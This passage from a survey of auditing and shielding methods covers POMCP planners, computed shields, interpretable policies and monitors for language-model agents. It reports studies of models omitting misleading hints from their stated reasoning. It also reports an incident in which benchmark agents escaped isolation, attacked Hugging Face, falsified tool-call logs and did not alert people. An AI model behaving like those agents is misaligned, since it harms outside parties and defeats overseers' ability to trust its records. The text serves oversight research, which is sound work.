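However, the published shielding procedure doesn't quite match this rule. It removes an action only if that action's own rule fails, and the template has a rule for recharging but none for moving. The shield would therefore stop needless recharging but wouldn't stop the robot from leaving a station with a nearly empty battery. Mazzi and colleagues write that the shield forces the robot to recharge, so their program may do more than the published steps. The higher rewards don't show whether it does, because the faulty planner made both kinds of mistake. An expert could explicitly block the dangerous mistake by writing a rule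 for moving, such as "leave a station only when the chance of reaching the next one is at least u".

### Learning a shield from a faulty planner

These experiments show that a shield derived from a planner can correct that planner's mistakes, but they don't show that this always works. In Tiger and Rocksample, the expert's hard minimums kept the thresholds from falling to the level of the planner's mistakes. The battery threshold hardly changed even without a hard minimum.

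In velocity regulation, the thresholds loosened as the fault grew, despite the risk limit, so the planner with the largest fault got the most permissive shield. A developer could avoid this by learning the rule once from a well-configured planner and using it to shield a faster, less reliable one.

### Shields computed from a model

A rule fitted to traces guarantees only its own hard constraints. To guarantee that an agent never enters an unsafe state, a program has to calculate where each action could lead.

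Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, add a shield to POMCP that blocks actions while it plans. They require the agent to reach its goal with probability 1 and enter an unsafe state with probability 0. Whether a policy can meet this requirement from a given belief depends only on the belief's support, the set of states the agent might be in, and not on the probabilities of those states. Before the agent starts, a solver finds a collection of supports from which some policy meets the requirement. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a support outside this collection.

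In one example, a robot on a slippery grid tries to move one cell but overshoots by one cell 20% of the time. After its first move east, it might be in either of two cells. Moving east again could make it hit an obstacle if it is in the farther cell, so the shield blocks that move, however unlikely the collision is.

Sheng and colleagues compared applying the shield only to the first action, as the rule-based shield does, with applying it to every action during the simulations. Both methods avoided unsafe states in every test, while ordinary POMCP entered them on every benchmark. The assurance of safety comes mainly from the proof, because each test had only ten runs, and an agent that fails in one run in 20 would pass such a test about 60% of the time.

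On a 9 × 9 grid where the robot also had to refuel, the average reward was −262 when the shield checked only the first action and 905 when it checked every action. The rule-based shield may lose reward in the same way, although nobody has tested this on its own tasks.

The guarantee can fail when the shield checks only the first action, because POMCP's particles may miss an unsafe state, as Sheng and colleagues acknowledge. With 10,000 independent particles, a state with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing. The guarantee also requires a model that includes every transition that can happen. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, explain that the program doesn't need exact probabilities, but a shielded agent may break the requirement if the model has the wrong transitions.

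These shields also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible supports grows exponentially with the number of states. Sheng and colleagues could not compute a shield within an hour for one refuelling problem with 1,081 states. They then split each problem into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computed a shield for each part. This worked on a version of Rocksample with 1.2 million states, though a shield computed this way may forbid some safe actions. Carr and colleagues also tried both methods on a 20 × 20 grid, where computing a shield for the whole grid timed out but computing it in parts took 27 minutes.

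Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2022), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, computed shields for agents that can run out of power. Their program finds the lowest safe battery level for each action and each set of states the agent might be in, and applies these limits throughout POMCP's search. An underwater vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid survived all 100 runs with the shield and 6% of runs without it. Computing the shield took about eight minutes. The method assumes that the agent can read its battery level or knows how far off the reading could be.

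Guaranteeing safety can make an agent slower. In a simulation of an electric car in Manhattan, ordinary POMCP reached its destination in time in 56% of runs, compared with 50% for the shielded version, because ordinary POMCP took a faster route with a small risk of running out of power.

| Shield | Guarantee | What it needs | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fitted to traces | Blocks actions that break the rule by more than the tolerance | Traces and a template | Took 23 seconds for Rocksample with 247,808 states |
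| Computed for the whole model | No unsafe states, if the model and the support are right | Every possible transition and observation | Succeeded with 4,157 states but timed out on some smaller models |
| Computed in parts | The same, but may block more safe actions | The same, and a way to divide the task | Succeeded with 1.2 million states |

The rule-based shield scales well because the computation needed to fit it depends on the length of the trace and the number of thresholds, not on the number of states. It can also handle tasks where some risk is unavoidable. In Tiger, no number of growls rules out either door, so a shield that allowed no chance of meeting the tiger would never let the agent open one. In velocity regulation, Mazzi and colleagues note that the robot can be sure of avoiding collisions only if it always moves slowly.

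Other researchers compute shields that permit a limited risk, but mainly for agents that can see the state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a limit on the chance of an unsafe outcome over a whole run, whereas the rule-based shield restricts individual decisions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically models a grid world and calculates the risk of every action in every state.

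These calculations normally require the transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues say these are seldom known in practice. Their shield is safe for every probability in a range that a developer can estimate from samples. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with only the possible transitions and updates the shield as the agent learns how likely they are.

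A shield cannot correct a false belief that it takes as input. If a Tiger agent's model wrongly treats listening as infallible, the agent is certain of the tiger's location after one growl. A rule that requires 96.6% confidence would then let it open a door, and so would a shield computed from the same model.

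## Applying these methods to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, writes some text, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Its trace is a transcript of messages and tool calls. Most of the agents in the earlier sections choose from a short list of actions, in situations that a few named quantities can describe. A language-model agent's actions and situations can't be listed or described so simply. With a command line, for example, it can do almost anything a computer allows. It also writes out reasons for its actions, and an inspector has to decide how far to believe them.

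### Which steps of the trace procedure carry over

The belief is the hardest part to replace, because it sums up the agent's whole history. For a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent is the whole conversation so far, and two long conversations are almost never identical. Someone therefore has to decide which situations count as the same before an inspector can ask what the agent usually does in them.

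| Step in XPOMCP | Does it carry over? | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Record the belief and action | Partly: messages and tool calls are easy to log, but there is no belief | The conversation up to that step |
| Write a rule template | No: there are no probabilities to set thresholds on | True-or-false statements, such as "the user has confirmed", and rules about their order |
| Turn each step into a clause | Yes, once each step has labels | Labels from a program or a language model |
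| Break as few clauses as possible | Yes | None needed |
| Settle ties between thresholds | Only for rules with numbers, such as a spending limit | None needed |
| Rank violations by distance | No: the Hellinger distance compares beliefs | How improbable the step is, judging by other runs |

If an agent usually asked for confirmation before payments above $200 and seldom before smaller ones, a solver could recover that threshold from the agent's traces, as it does in Tiger. Recent work on language-model agents has mostly fitted automata or probabilities to traces instead.

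### Automata from recorded runs

The simplest way to group situations is by the last thing that happened. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) replace each message with a short label, usually the name of the tool, so a coding agent's run might become "search, edit, search, run". Their program builds an automaton with a start state and one state for each label. It draws an arrow wherever one label directly followed another, and drops most arrows for transitions that occurred only once.

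The automata built from twelve public datasets had 7 to 43 states, and each took about a tenth of a second or less to build. On new traces, they could follow at least 99.7% of the steps on average. They rejected at least 99.9% of traces with shuffled steps, so they capture something about the order of steps.

However, such an automaton stores only the last label. An inspector couldn't use it to check that a coding agent runs the tests only after editing a file, because the "search" state is the same whether or not the agent has already made an edit.

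An extracted automaton may describe the software around the model more than the model itself. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the traces of four language models on customer service tasks, and it had a transition for every step that each model took. This is weak evidence on its own, because the transitions came from those same traces. Stronger evidence is that automata built separately for each model had nearly the same states and a common core of 80% to 92% of their transitions.

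Fitting the automaton says nothing about whether a run went well. The share of steps it could follow was no better than guessing at separating failed runs from successful ones. The probability of each step was more useful. The program estimates the chance that label a comes next in state q as

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + number of labels)

where C(q, a) counts how often a followed q in the traces and C(q) counts everything that followed q. With 25 labels and 100 earlier visits to a state, a step never seen there before gets a probability of 1/125, or 0.8%. A classifier that combined such figures with details like message length and error rates reached an AUC of 0.80 on a set of coding tasks and 0.89 on a benchmark with safety labels. The classifier is harder to read than the automaton, though, so the prediction doesn't come with an equally clear explanation.

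The researchers also tried to catch failing runs early. On the coding tasks, a monitor with two simple rules raised its alarm about a third of the way through a run. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were right, but 84.3% of all runs failed, so alarms raised at random would have been right almost as often. In 1,000 such runs, the monitor would correctly flag about 805 of the 843 failures but also flag about 132 of the 157 successes, a false alarm rate of 84%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run would earn a slightly higher F1 score, 0.914 compared with 0.904.

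### Letting a language model choose the labels

Tool names make poor labels when an agent does nearly everything through one command line. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, therefore ask a language model for the labels:

1. The model reads all the runs and proposes categories for the actions and their results.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and gives every step one action category and one result category.
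4. A learning algorithm called Alergia turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each one to the next.

Alergia merges two points in the runs only if what happened afterwards was statistically similar, so it can distinguish two situations even when the last step was the same.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied this to an agent that tests the security of practice machines, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. On one machine, after finding a usable weakness, the agent used it immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. The chain makes this inefficiency easy to see, but the researchers say they don't know exactly why it happens. The 30% is also a rough estimate, because if all 20 runs passed through that state once, it represents only six runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

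The same language model controlled the agent and labelled its traces, so the labels could repeat the agent's misreading of a result. A second model or a person could label a sample of steps to find out how often this happens.

The researchers also gave the chains' contents to a weaker model. The best of four ways of doing this raised its successes from 3 to 17 in 60 runs, and the worst lowered them to 1. As with the rules that Meli and colleagues gave back to POMCP, the improvement is only weak evidence that the chains describe the first agent correctly.

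### Predicting unsafe behaviour

A Markov chain can also estimate the risk that an agent will reach an unsafe state. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) start with true-or-false statements chosen by an expert. For a household agent, these might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away too long". Each combination of true and false values is a state, and they use recorded runs to estimate the probabilities of moving between states. While the agent works, a monitor calculates the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this chance falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

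Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

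Without a monitor, the two figures add up to 100%, so each run apparently ended in one way or the other. With the strictest stopping rule, 87% of runs ended in neither way. The monitor must have stopped most of the runs that the agent would have completed safely. Warnings prevented far fewer safe completions, presumably because an agent that has left the stove on can go back, turn it off and continue.

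Wang and colleagues directly measured false alarms only on a self-driving system that contains no language model. The monitor raised alarms on none of the safe drives at a threshold of 30%, on 75% of them at a threshold of 50%, and on all of them at a threshold of 70%.

The estimates are uncertain because the researchers used only 30 traces per task. They calculated that guaranteeing the household estimates to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take at least 530 traces and sometimes about 100,000. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the expert's statements captured everything relevant about the past.

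### Checking tool calls against written rules

When an inspector already knows what the agent must do, there is no need to learn a model of its behaviour. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example in which an agent answered the same question about a body of code twice. In one run it looked up the code first, and in the other it gave the same correct answer without looking anything up. A test of the answers can't tell these runs apart, but a rule about the trace can:

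no answer until a lookup

This formula is in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events in a single run, whereas the CTL formulas for search trees describe branching futures. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what these agents must do.

A program can check the rule with a three-state automaton. It starts in "waiting" and moves to "satisfied" at the first lookup, or to "violated" if an answer comes first. Unlike the automata of Cho and colleagues, this one is derived from the requirement, so errors that recur in the traces can't make it less strict. *LogicGuard* (2025) checks an agent's actions in Minecraft in a similar way.

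Other systems check each tool call before it runs. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition, and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment and the amount is above a limit, the system asks the user to confirm. This works much like the shields for POMCP, except that the rule's author has to name the relevant events, so a rule about one payment tool doesn't cover other tools that can move money.

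The condition on a payment is easy to check because the amount is in the call, but deciding whether a message reveals private information takes judgement. *ShieldAgent* (2025) groups the written rules that apply to an action, then plans how to check whether each condition is true, using various tools. Its benchmark labels the policies that each unsafe run breaks. The safe runs come from an agent that followed its instructions and complied fully with the policies, so they may be easier to recognise as safe than the untidy runs in an ordinary log.

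Language models seem suited to some of this work. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that they judge single statements about a step very accurately, but it also examined their limitations in reasoning about the order of events. It therefore makes sense to have a model label the steps and an ordinary program apply the temporal rule to those labels. Small labelling errors still add up over a long run, as a surrogate's errors do, and a single wrong label can cause a false alarm or hide a violation.

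### The agent's own account of its reasons

Many language models write out their thinking, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An inspector should treat this text more like a surrogate than the record of the decision it appears to be, because it is a candidate explanation whose fidelity has to be measured.

To test whether a model's text reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually give it a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the model chooses the hinted answer, they check whether its text mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with 12 models whose weights are public. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and wasn't clearly higher for larger models. Models least often acknowledged hints that involved social pressure, such as the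 user's opinion, and most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules.

These rates depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues (not the HYDRAVIPER team) had earlier reported 39%. *Lie to Me* attributes the gap to differences in the hints, the model version and the criteria for counting a mention. A single published rate is therefore a poor guide to how a particular agent will behave on a particular job.

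It also matters which text the inspector sees, because the final messages leave out much of the evidence. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only 28.6% of the answers they showed the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that followed a hint, and in 55.4% of them the thinking mentioned the hint but the answer did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

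Silence about an influence is weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a remark in an email swayed an agent. The agent mentions 75% of the things that sway it and never mentions anything that doesn't. If its thinking leaves out the remark, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 20%

With a mention rate of 40%, it falls only to 37.5%. A better test is to remove the remark, run the agent again several times from the same point, and see whether its choice changes. These studies also used exam questions with one planted hint, but an agent several hours into a task has read thousands of things that might have influenced it, and nobody knows in advance which to look for.

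### Auditing 1,300 transcripts after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 of them found a way to share messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they conducted the investigation.

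They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Three people couldn't read this, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model:

1. Simple text patterns sorted the board's entries. Over a million turned out to be fragments of about 5,900 files.
2. The model went through every transcript twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It explained each passage it flagged and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
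3. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, then wrote reports.
4. The investigators spot-checked the reports against the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues also tested whether their set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 board messages at random and had an agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and only the likely sender for another six. They conclude that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, 93 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 86% and 97%.

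This check changed the investigation. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The larger set came from a simple search for every agent that had used the board.

| Question | Finding | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Did agents recognise that the attack was outside their task? | They often wrote that it was | This check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts |
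| Did any try to alert people? | Three to six considered it, and none did | The search may have missed cases |
| Did they try to hide from people? | Signs were rare and weak | A few stronger cases could exist |
| Were the records genuine? | At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, all in small tests | Subtler falsification could have escaped notice |
| Why did they join the attack? | For 97 of 100 agents, the reading model noted an interest in how the benchmark was scored | The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully |

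The falsified tool calls undermine the assumption, shared by every trace method in the earlier sections, that the log shows what the agent did. POMCP can't alter its log, but an agent that can run commands may be able to, so an inspector needs a second record that the agent can't access. An earlier search for deception missed the falsified calls, and the investigators found them only after following up its results and adding a search for tampering.

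The agents that read the transcripts were another weak point. Wijk and colleagues caught several of these agents' errors late and expect that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. As in a planted-fault test, they could hide invented transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones to measure how much such a reader misses.

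The agents' written thinking was the main evidence about their motives. It was often incriminating, and a search for attempts to manipulate it found none. But about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that the investigators couldn't query, and that OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun an agent with a suspected motive removed to see whether it still joined the attack.

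## Weighing scale against the ability to audit

POMCP can handle very large problems because it never computes a complete policy, but an auditor needs one to check every possible decision. How much scale and auditability conflict depends on how hard the task is to solve, how hard the policy is to query, and how much of the policy people can read.

### How hard planning is

Planning is fairly easy when the agent can see the state. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, put the work for an MDP with K states, K actions and K steps at about K⁴ operations, so doubling all three multiplies the work by 16. When the state is hidden, the best action can depend on everything the agent has done and observed. The Tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so there are 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, possible histories after 20 steps.

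*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) summarises what researchers have proved about whether any policy can earn at least a given reward.

| Problem | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| MDP, limited number of steps | P | A program can answer in a time that grows as a power of the problem's size |
| POMDP, finite-state controllers only | NP-complete | A program can quickly check a proposed controller, but nobody knows a fast way to find one |
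| POMDP, any policy, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | At least as hard, and probably much harder |
| POMDP, any policy, unlimited steps with discounting | Undecidable | No program can answer correctly in every case |

The result in the second row helps an inspector, who has to check a controller but doesn't have to find one. The best unrestricted policy may be too long to write down.

This advantage holds under some uncertainty about the model. Bovy and colleagues study tasks in which any of several models might be correct and the controller has to do well in the worst of them. For many such tasks, finding a good controller is believed to be harder than solving NP-complete problems, but checking a given controller still takes only one calculation per model.

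Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't generally make planning easy. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed fraction of the best one for every POMDP, unless P = PSPACE. They stress that existing algorithms may still be fast and nearly optimal on many problems. Tiger is one such problem, because almost all of its 4 × 10¹⁵ histories reduce to a lead of zero, one or two growls.

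Dobson and colleagues identify a class of problems that are easier to solve approximately. They call a problem ρ-decodable if a program that sees only the latest observation can guess the true state with probability at least ρ, whichever state it is. If ρ is 0.5, the chance that the last ten guesses were all wrong is about one in a thousand, so the planner can nearly always ignore anything older. It doesn't know which guess was right, so it tracks the probability of each possibility. The running time is at most

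(size of the input)^constant × (C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε)/ρ)

where A, O and S are the numbers of actions, observations and states, H is the number of steps, ε is the acceptable loss of reward, and the Cs are unspecified constants. This is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows, but only as fast as a logarithm.

The bound has little practical use so far. With ten actions, observations, states and steps, an acceptable loss of 0.1, perfect guesses and every constant set to 1, the second factor is already about 10²³. The bound is even larger for the velocity regulation robot because each sensor reading concerns only one of its eight segments. Even a perfect sensor would leave 3⁷ = 2,187 possibilities for the other seven, so ρ can't exceed 1/2,187, which makes the exponent over 2,000 times larger. The algorithm also outputs its policy as a huge table, which would be no easier to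 read than POMCP's search.

### The sizes each method reaches

Silver and Veness tested POMCP on three versions of Rocksample, with 12,544, 247,808 and 7,372,800 states. On the smallest, it scored 20.71, compared with 21.46 for the best conventional planner. On the largest, it scored 15.32, and the only comparison, a simpler program that simulated random futures without building a search tree, scored 7.56. POMCP also played a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and sank every ship more than 50 moves sooner than random play. For problems of this size, nobody knows the best possible score, so an inspector can't tell how much reward the planner is missing.

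The largest reported cases for the methods in the earlier sections give a rough idea of their limits.

| Method | Largest case reported | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| OMDT, with a proof that the tree is optimal | 533 states, trees of depth 3 | Every decision, and that no tree of that depth earns more |
| DTPAYNT, used to shrink an existing tree | 1.5 million states | Every decision |
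| Verification of decision trees with PRISM | Seven drones, about 1,800 tests per tree | The chance of a collision, if the model is right |
| Shield computed for a whole model | 4,157 states | That the agent avoids unsafe states, if the model is right |
| Shield computed in parts | 1.2 million states | The same |
| XPOMCP's rules from traces | 247,808 states | Recorded decisions |
| POMCP alone | About 10⁵⁶ states | Nothing until it has acted |

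These figures come from different tasks and computers, so they aren't exact limits. For a controller, the number of memory nodes may matter more than the number of states, as it does in Tiger when the agent's hearing is poor.

The number of states can make a task look more complicated than it is. In Rocksample, each rock doubles the number of states, so the largest version, with 15 rocks on a 15 × 15 grid, has 15 × 15 × 2¹⁵ = 7,372,800 states. But a rule such as "sample a rock when at least 80% sure it is valuable" stays the same length however many rocks there are. Rules and shields computed in parts can therefore work for large problems made of many similar pieces, but they help much less when the right decision depends on all the pieces together.

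### Questions that are easy for trees and hard for networks

Questions about a policy may be hard for a program to answer even when it has the complete policy. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, linear models and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, by how hard it is to answer four such questions.

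Suppose a delivery robot brakes if there is a staircase ahead, or if the floor is wet and the robot is carrying a load. Otherwise it drives on. The robot is now on a dry floor with no staircase ahead and no load, so it drives on.

| Question | Answer for the robot | Tree | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to change the decision? | One: add a staircase | P | P | NP-complete |
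| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | "No staircase and no load" does | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Two facts | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some inputs are known, how many cases lead to each decision? | With no staircase, three of four lead to driving on | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The classes coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P contain problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

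The first question is easy to answer for a tree because every decision corresponds to a branch. A program can go through the branches that end in "brake", count how many of the robot's current inputs each one contradicts, and take the lowest count. The staircase branch contradicts one input and the wet-floor branch contradicts two, so the answer is one. The same method works for a tree with a million branches.

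A neural network has no list of branches for an auditor to check. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can imitate any logical formula, so a fast method for answering audit questions about every network would also quickly solve problems for which computer scientists have sought fast methods for decades. Trying every combination of inputs is infeasible for a large network, since 180 yes-or-no inputs have about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ combinations.

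The results support the common belief that trees are easier to explain than networks, but they don't show that trees are always easy to explain or that linear models are better or worse than trees. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't measure what people can understand. The results describe the worst case, so a particular network may be easy to analyse. They also concern single decisions, whereas a question such as "can the robot ever reach the stairs?" also requires a model of what happens after each action. *Local vs. Global Interpretability (2024)* extends the approach from single decisions to the overall logic of a model.

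### Measuring readability without people

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to measure how readable policies are without running user studies. They distilled trained neural networks from a public collection into about 40,000 smaller policies for 16 tasks. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

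The smaller policies were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests can combine several features, and small neural networks. The trees had 4 to 128 nodes. Most came from DAgger or behaviour cloning, which copies the teacher's recorded actions. Others came from Q-DAgger, the algorithm behind VIPER.

The researchers then rewrote the policies as plain Python code, with every calculation spelled out in order. For Mountain Car, one linear policy became three formulas, where x is the car's position and v is its speed:

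- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. When it is at x = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, and moving right at a speed of 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. When it is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. The policy is roughly "push the way you are already moving", but a reader has to work through some examples to see that.

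Kohler and colleagues measured how long this code takes to choose an action, as a proxy for how hard it is to work out one decision by hand. They also measured the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy. A large tree can score well on time but badly on size because each decision uses only one branch.

The rewriting was necessary because software libraries hide most of the difference between policies. Before the rewriting, policies of the same kind had almost the same time and size, however many parameters they had. Afterwards, larger policies scored worse, as they should. Trees did better than networks on time, but networks could do better on size than trees with a similar number of parameters.

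| Task | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 8 | A small network offered the best balance of readability and reward |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | Some fairly readable policies solved the task |
| Pong | 20 | A tree offered the best balance, and the least readable policies failed |
| Seaquest | 180 | No distilled policy solved the game |

No kind of policy was best on every task. Small networks tended to earn the most reward on the simple control tasks, and trees tended to do so on the Atari games. Making a policy more readable didn't always lower its reward, and on Pong, readability seemed necessary for a distilled policy to succeed. The original network met the Pong target without being simple, because the researchers set the target no higher than that network's score. They suggest that simplicity can help a policy to generalise.

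The Seaquest result also shows less than it seems to. Distillation can produce a tree that fails even when a better small tree exists, as VIPER did on the larger FrozenLake grid. The number of inputs partly depends on how the software describes the game, since INTERPRETER could discard most of its own Seaquest features. Seaquest also has 18 actions, compared with six in Pong, so the inputs may not be the only obstacle.

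Finally, the researchers trained a model to predict readability from seven properties of each task. The number of inputs was the most useful property for predicting both time (81% of the total importance) and size (36%). This is partly a result of how time and size are measured, because a linear formula or network needs more multiplications for every extra input. With only 16 tasks, the percentages could also change considerably if different tasks were selected.

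The main weakness is that nobody read any of the policies. Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than equations. The time measure agrees with those studies, but the size measure sometimes favours networks, and only a test with readers could show which is right for a given purpose. A computer multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 almost as fast as it compares two numbers, but most people take longer to multiply. Replacing "feature 12" with "distance to the nearest person" makes a program longer but easier to understand. The measures may help narrow down thousands of candidates before a user study, but not replace the study.

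The study also timed a solver that checked whether policies could choose certain actions in certain situations. Larger networks took longer to check, but the study tested only networks and linear policies, so this experiment doesn't show that trees are easier to verify. The study cites Barceló and colleagues for the claim that the computation needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its size, but they proved the weaker result that the problems belong to classes for which nobody knows a fast general method.

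### Readable policies or inspection from outside

In the 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than try to explain black-box models. Vos and Verwer draw on two of Rudin's points, that a separate explanation can mislead people because it can't capture everything a complicated model does, and that interpretable models don't always perform worse.

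The first point is hard to dispute for surrogates. If a tree agrees with a network in every situation, the developer can run the tree instead. If it doesn't, the tree is wrong about the network somewhere, and reading it won't reveal where. When the developer runs the tree, anything a solver proves about it, as in toy Pong, is also true of the agent.

Whether a readable policy performs worse depends on the task. The trees Vos and Verwer found fell well short of the best possible reward on five of their 13 tasks, so their conclusion that there is no trade-off in small environments is too strong. SYMPOL's readable tree also did far worse than a neural network on Lunar Lander. Where a poor decision can hurt someone, a policy that makes more of them is a safety problem too, even if it is easy to understand.

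Mazzi and colleagues argue that developers need planners such as POMCP for large problems, so somebody has to inspect these planners from outside. They add that methods for building a provably safe policy scale poorly and have never worked with planners of this kind. Computed shields now run inside POMCP on problems with over a million states, which weakens that objection.

Even if developers will use capable planners anyway, a hospital or regulator can refuse to accept a system that nobody can check. Outside inspection mainly finds what the inspector thought to look for. It can also fail when faults are common enough to loosen XPOMCP's thresholds, or when agents falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

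But rejecting the planner doesn't produce a readable alternative. In pocman, for example, the rules ILP learned covered little beyond avoiding ghosts. Someone who needs an agent for a task like this has to inspect the planner, limit what it can do, or do without it.

The disagreement is therefore often about whether a readable policy can perform well enough, which developers can test before they commit to an opaque one. A developer who chooses the opaque system should report the reward of the best readable policy they found and how they searched for it. Distilling a single tree isn't an adequate search, because direct optimisation sometimes finds a far better tree of the same size.

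### Choosing a method

Five questions narrow down the choice.

1. **How large is the problem?** Look at how many facts a good decision depends on, as well as the number of states. If this number is small, start with a tree or a controller. If its reward is acceptable, run it and skip the surrogate.
2. **Is there a model?** With every transition and its probability, a developer can use OMDT, exact verification and computed shields. A simulator is enough for distillation, POMCP and planted-fault tests. With only a log, an inspector can extract rules and test them on held-out runs.
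3. **Does the audit need a guarantee, or is it a search for faults?** To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand fails, an inspector needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For one in a million, the figure is 3 million. Beyond what testing can reach, the guarantee has to come from a policy that a solver can check or from a shield.
4. **Who will read the result?** Engineers can use a solver's output or a list of exceptions. Other readers may need a rule of one or two lines. In either case, ask them to predict the agent's actions instead of rating the explanation.
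5. **What does an error cost?** Compare this with the cost of using a weaker but readable policy.

Suppose a delivery service makes 10,000 runs a year and has 1,000 recorded runs without an accident. The true accident rate could still be about 0.3%, or 30 accidents a year. A readable policy that a solver has proved safe would cost $2 more per run, or $20,000 a year. At that accident rate, the readable policy is worth the money if an accident costs more than about $670. The rate may be much lower, so more test runs could change the answer.

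A warehouse with 20 aisles, each with one of three levels of clutter, has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible states, but the right speed for a robot depends mainly on the aisle it is in. Mazzi and colleagues imagine an audit in which an expert finds that the robot usually goes fast when the chance of clutter is below 7%, then adds a 5% limit on the risk of a collision.

POMCP with a rule of this kind suits the task, and a floor manager can read the rule. The developer should apply the risk limit directly to the robot's current belief, because a rule fitted to traces can allow riskier decisions.

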